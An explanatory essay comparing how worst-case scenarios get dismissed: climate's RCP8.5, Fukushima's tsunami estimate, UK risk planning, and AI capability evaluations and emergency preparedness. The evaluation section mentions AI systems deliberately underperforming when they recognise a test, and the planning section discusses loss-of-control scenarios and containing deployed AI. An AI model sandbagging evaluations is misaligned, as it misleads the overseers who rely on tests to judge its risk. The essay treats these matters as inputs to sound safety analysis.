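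In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario to happen. They criticized an input, so people can check the criticism without first agreeing on how probable the whole scenario is.

The better-known criticism came from Hausfather and Peters (2020), who asked people in *Emissions* to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. According to a neutral summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), they reasoned that global coal use seemed to have peaked and that existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming by 2100, not 5 °C. Presenting 5 °C as the expected outcome could exaggerate the cost of climate action and make people defeatist. They also argued that people who use a scenario published without even a rough likelihood will supply their own.

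### When the total is right and the parts are wrong

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that the scenario's total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total. They also found it the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current policies. They see scenarios as planning tools, not predictions, and think planners need one that covers bad outcomes. "If RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it," they wrote, as quoted in Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*.

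The 1% match is less impressive than it sounds because total emissions combine those from burning fossil fuels and those from clearing land. If a scenario overstates fossil fuel emissions by two billion tonnes and understates land-clearing emissions by the same amount, its total is exactly right even though it assumes too much coal use. The error then matters more each decade because the scenario's coal use keeps growing. The hot climate models could also match past warming through errors that cancel.

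Hausfather and Peters objected that the projections to 2050 depended on highly uncertain estimates of emissions from land. Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario again in their *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020). According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, their main point was that the climate responds to the amount of carbon dioxide that reaches the atmosphere, whatever its source.

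The two sides were partly discussing different periods. Projected warming hardly differs between the scenarios for the next two decades, so an engineer designing a drain to last until 2040 could use RCP8.5 without much harm. An engineer designing a port to last until 2100 would get a very different answer from RCP8.5 than from the other scenarios. Hausfather and Peters had the stronger argument about the end of the century. The argument for using RCP8.5 up to mid-century was reasonable, but mainly because the choice of scenario made little difference over that period.

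### What replaced it

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven emissions scenarios for CMIP7, the seventh round of shared climate simulations, which modelling groups are now starting. They judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. The new High scenario goes "as high as plausible" and assumes that governments undo existing climate policies and that the growth of renewables slows considerably.

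The modellers released the detailed data on 1 September 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| | SSP5-8.5 | New High scenario | New Medium scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total CO₂ emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
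| Median warming in 2100 | 4.7 °C | 3.3 °C | 2.9 °C |

The Medium scenario, which assumes that the policies of 2025 continue, is 1.8 °C cooler in 2100 than SSP5-8.5, the old worst case. Hausfather attributes about 0.7 °C of that difference to real changes in policy and technology. The rest exists because the world was probably never heading for SSP5-8.5.

Van Vuuren and colleagues also dropped the most optimistic scenarios, because they contradicted observation. Those scenarios had emissions falling quickly from 2020, which didn't happen. The new Very Low scenario therefore passes 1.5 °C, peaks at around 1.8 °C in mid-century and then cools. The committee removed both the best and worst cases by the same standard, which is a good sign that it wasn't just removing whichever extreme it disliked.

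The committee gave no probabilities but required each scenario to have a "non-negligible likelihood", and it called plausibility a subjective judgement. It accepted that the future might fall outside the range. It also assumed that climate damage would not affect the economy, which matters most in the High scenario. According to E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone*, the committee concluded that the old worst case was too extreme to be useful to policymakers. An article from AEI, an American think tank, argues that even the new High scenario may be implausible, and cites a reviewer who had questioned an earlier draft of that scenario.

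A bad outcome can remain possible after one path to it has been ruled out. If the climate responds to emissions more strongly than the central estimate, the High scenario could produce 4.4 °C of warming by 2100, close to the old median. The Medium scenario still has a one in four chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2150. Hausfather and colleagues point out that if High emissions continue into the next century, warming eventually reaches about the level of RCP8.5. A coastal planner can stop assuming a fivefold increase in coal use, but should keep some allowance for 4 °C.

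### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Reactors 1 to 4 at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, on Japan's Pacific coast, stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. The station's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed its defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench offshore, including stretches with no record of one. It put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch.

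In 2008 TEPCO's engineers took a model of an 1896 earthquake further north, moved it to the trench off Fukushima, and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. The Japanese government's investigation committee later found that managers were told that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. It also found that Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear manager, and Masao Yoshida, who ran the plant during the accident, considered the estimate hypothetical and did not expect such a wave. TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method further and did not strengthen the plant in the meantime. It gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011.

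Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres into the plant. The water knocked out most of the backup power, cooling failed, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was "manmade", because TEPCO and its regulators had known of the danger and failed to act.

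None of the four grounds applied in 2008. The trench was still there, no test had shown the plant to be safe from such a wave, and the plant was due to run for years within the forecast period. The managers' best argument was that nobody had recorded a similar earthquake off Fukushima, but this did not contradict the warning. Even if the warning was correct and that stretch of trench had a 6% chance of such an earthquake every 30 years, the chance of seeing none in 400 years was 0.94^(400/30), or about 44%.

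It was reasonable to ask for more research, but a mistake to treat the estimate as irrelevant until the research was finished, because there were cheaper measures than a seawall, such as watertight doors and backup generators on higher ground. A seawall begun in 2008 would not have been ready in time. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court found that a wall designed around the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the real tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake and from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that waterproofing could have prevented the disaster. Although the estimate did not match the actual earthquake, it was enough to show that flooding would disable the plant.

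### The UK's reasonable worst case

To decide which bad outcomes to prepare for, British emergency planners describe a reasonable worst case for each risk in the National Risk Register. This is "the worst plausible manifestation of that particular risk", after discounting highly unlikely variations. For flooding, the scenario might include several submerged cities, but not every city on the same night. It is deliberately milder than the worst anyone can imagine, to keep planning proportionate.

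The department responsible for a risk drafts its scenario, and experts challenge it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) say in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the confidential assessment behind the register excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Their sources for this date from 2018 and 2021, and the government has since extended the two-year limit to five years for accidents and natural hazards.

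A likelihood floor can exclude a danger that is well above it. Suppose a type of disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and an analyst divides it into twenty detailed stories, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance. If every story is below the floor, the register leaves out the whole danger. The detail that makes *AI 2027* vivid could have the same effect. Planners can avoid this by applying the floor to the type of disaster first and then choosing a story to represent it.

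A fixed planning period is too short if preparations take longer. A planner who looks only two years ahead will start a four-year seawall project too late. A scenario can safely be set aside as too distant only if there will still be time to prepare once it falls within the period. Training a few government experts in AI might take a year, while new legal powers or secure computing facilities could take several.

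The UK's 2017 risk register put the reasonable worst case for a new infectious disease at up to 100 deaths, because planners expected pandemics to be influenza. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. An influenza pandemic had been the register's top risk since 2008, but Mengesha and colleagues note that planners did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. In 2024 the UK's official COVID-19 inquiry recommended that planners stop relying on a single reasonable worst case for each risk and assess a wider range of scenarios.

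The register classifies AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, so there is no detailed reasonable worst case for an AI emergency. This classification does not indicate whether such an emergency is plausible.

### What physical limits can exclude

Forecasts of AI have their own version of the coal question. AI companies need chips, electricity and data, and a scenario that uses more of these than anyone can supply by its date can be set aside. The computing used to train an AI system is roughly

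C = N × s × u × t

where N is the number of chips, s is the number of calculations each can do per second, u is the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and t is the training time in seconds.

A planner could reject a scenario that needs 10,000 times GPT-4's computing three months from now, because nobody can build enough power connections or chip factories in that time. A data centre with one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, can run about 700,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023. This assumes each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and runs at 40% efficiency, the site would do about 2.4 × 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days of training, roughly a hundred times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The scenario would therefore take nearly ninety such sites working together.

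The exclusion holds only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated in 2024 that a training run of about that size would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. Newer chips also do more calculations per watt.

AI capability can keep growing even under a firm limit on computing. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If this continued for two years, the result that needed ninety sites would need about eleven. Companies can also make an existing AI system more capable with better tools, or run more copies of it, without training a larger one.

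Data limits are the least conclusive ground for setting a worst case aside. Human-written text is finite, but companies can also train AI systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in programming and mathematics, and they can generate as many of these as they like. A shortage of text could therefore slow progress in writing or judgement but have much less effect on coding.

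Physical limits are the strongest grounds for dismissing scenarios that depend on a sudden expansion of hardware. They are much weaker grounds for dismissing a scenario in which AI speeds up research on the same chips. To reject that scenario, a critic needs evidence of bottlenecks or steeply diminishing returns in the research itself. As with RCP8.5, a critic who rules out one route to an outcome still has to check the others.

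### Arguments from inability

The third ground, that a test has shown that an AI system lacks a capability, is central to how companies decide whether to release the system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, an inability argument, the company claims that the system couldn't cause a given harm even if it tried or someone asked it to.

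For cyberattacks, evaluators might first list the ways an AI system could help someone carry out a major attack, then identify the tasks each way requires, such as finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended network. They then build test tasks that are somewhat easier than the real ones. If the system fails these, they infer that it would fail the real tasks too. The argument does not hold if the list misses a route, if the test tasks are harder in some respect than the real ones, or if the evaluators have not elicited the system's best performance.

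Tests often understate what an AI system can do. A system that fails a task with poor tools may succeed with better ones, or after more training on that task. It may also do badly on purpose if it recognises the test. Evaluators therefore try to give a system at least the time, tools and number of attempts that a determined attacker would have.

The number of attempts also matters, both in testing and in an attack. Suppose an AI system fails all 100 independent attempts at a task. Its true success rate may still be almost 3%, because a system with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker who could make 50 attempts would then have a 78% chance of at least one success. Failing every test is good evidence against a capability that has to work the first time, but weaker evidence against one that an attacker can try repeatedly without penalty.

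When an inability argument fails, evaluators lose a reason for dismissing the capability, but they haven't shown that it exists. They may still have other reasons to think the system is safe enough to use, such as restrictions on who can use it or monitoring that catches an attack early.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the top level for cyber capability in its safety framework. A system at this level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical system and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

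In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to cause harm. But it also judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI put the burden of proof on the claim that Astra was safe. In August it tightened controls because it had too little evidence that Astra couldn't do everything in the definition, though it had no demonstration that Astra could. A company that waited for proof of the capability would have acted later. Anthropic set one severe case aside when it stated that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but it acknowledged a serious danger below that threshold, so its statement is not a finding that the model posed no weapons risk.

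The two judgements also rest on different kinds of test. Evaluators can let an AI system attack a simulated computer network from start to finish. They can't let anyone build and release a novel pathogen, so they must combine results on harmless parts of the work with expert opinion about the rest. It is therefore harder to make a convincing inability argument in biology. "Not crossed" may mean that the system clearly failed the tests or only that there was too little evidence of success, and these call for different amounts of caution.

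Comparing the companies by how many thresholds they say they have crossed is risky because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, developers' published thresholds differ substantially and outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a system has crossed one. They add that since early 2026 Anthropic has made any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures. Setting a scenario aside on a company's word therefore means trusting its tests, its choice of threshold and its willingness to act on the result.

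### When a finding of inability expires

AI capabilities, unlike recoverable coal, can double every few months, so a finding that an AI system lacks some ability should carry a date. Suppose the system's time horizon is eight hours, an attack would take a skilled person 64 hours, and horizons double every four months. The system is three doublings short, so the finding holds for about a year. If somebody builds tools that double the length of task the system can handle, it holds for eight months. If the original test also measured only half the system's true horizon, it holds for four. An attacker who accepts a low success rate may not have to wait even that long.

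The first case is about new AI systems, but the other two apply to the system evaluators already tested. Its developer can retest it when new tools appear and tighten access if necessary. But once the developer has published the system's weights, the numbers that make it run, it can no longer restrict access because nobody can recall the copies. A developer that justifies a release by what the system is unable to do should therefore demand a wider margin for publishing weights than for offering the system through its own servers.

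Tests also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and that AI systems may have seen the questions in training. A test that every new system passes can no longer show that one of them lacks a dangerous ability. To keep a decision to disregard a scenario from outlasting its evidence, evaluators should decide in advance what would make them reconsider it, such as a new system, a major improvement in tools, or success on an intermediate task that earlier systems always failed.

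### The fastest case in official scenario sets

Governments and international bodies have begun publishing sets of AI scenarios and have generally kept the fastest case. In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats the whole range as plausible, including the possibility that AI systems match or exceed people at most cognitive work by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, also considers it plausible that progress slows, continues at its current rate or speeds up dramatically by 2030. A dramatic speed-up could happen if AI systems accelerate AI research.

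*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five possible worlds, from Slow Burn to Take-off, the fastest. Mengesha and colleagues tested their own library of AI emergencies against these worlds. In a first assessment, every emergency could happen in at least two of them, although sometimes in a weaker form. Only 14% fitted Slow Burn, and most suited Take-off better. Even if a minister rejected Take-off altogether, every emergency could still happen in at least one other world, so the government would still need to plan for all of them.

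Including a fast scenario doesn't make it likely, and official scenario sets leave readers to decide how much weight it deserves. Hausfather and Peters identified the same problem in climate research. Given four scenarios without likelihoods, some people will assign each a 25% chance, and others will ignore the two at the ends. Giving rough likelihoods, while acknowledging that experts disagree, would be more useful than giving none.

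Sarma and colleagues warn against choosing comfortable futures that merely seem probable. They argue that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is probably true of a list of emergency contacts or a team that can investigate AI incidents, but less true of a costly power that only the worst case would require. It therefore helps to know which preparations would be useful only in the worst case.

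### Planning only for the severest scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues describe a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible and did not try to find the most likely ones. A lopsided set of scenarios can skew the resulting list of capabilities towards one kind of threat, as happened in an earlier American planning exercise in which 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

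For each scenario, the researchers asked whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how much it would help and how much harm it might do to others. A government can then apply different rules to the same ratings. It might want capabilities that help in many scenarios and seldom backfire, or only those indispensable in an existential disaster.

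Restricting the exercise to the most severe cases left only the seven scenarios that the researchers rated as existential. If the full set contains 28, as their description of the complete exercise suggests, a capability essential in all seven would still score only 25%. A low score under this rule therefore reflects how few scenarios qualified and doesn't show that the capability was useless in them.

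Of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, nine were useful in global catastrophes short of extinction. The other four, which only the existential scenarios required, were all forms of containment: cutting off computing power, AI systems themselves, their deployment, or the infrastructure they use. In this small sample, preparing for existential scenarios adds only four capabilities to those a government should be developing anyway.

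The list may not stay short, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities. If the same proportion held for the rest, about 20 capabilities would be specific to existential scenarios. The researchers did the ratings themselves, without a panel of outside experts. They rated each capability at most twice and described the numbers as illustrative. A different team would also have drawn up different scenarios.

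Bringing government institutions together and organising joint international action ranked near the top of the priorities under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright. Under that rule, the score for bringing institutions together fell to 4%, while containing deployed AI systems scored highest, at 32%. A minister who asks only what would stop the worst case might therefore neglect coordination that is useful in nearly all cases.

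The pilot also suggests that partial preparation may be of little use against loss of control of an AI system. In some of these scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so missing any one of them could make the response fail. Governments could also improvise less, as the estimated gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could organise on the spot was 62% for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyber threats. Much of the preparation would have to happen while the scenario still looked unlikely, and by design the method does not specify when a government should start paying for it.
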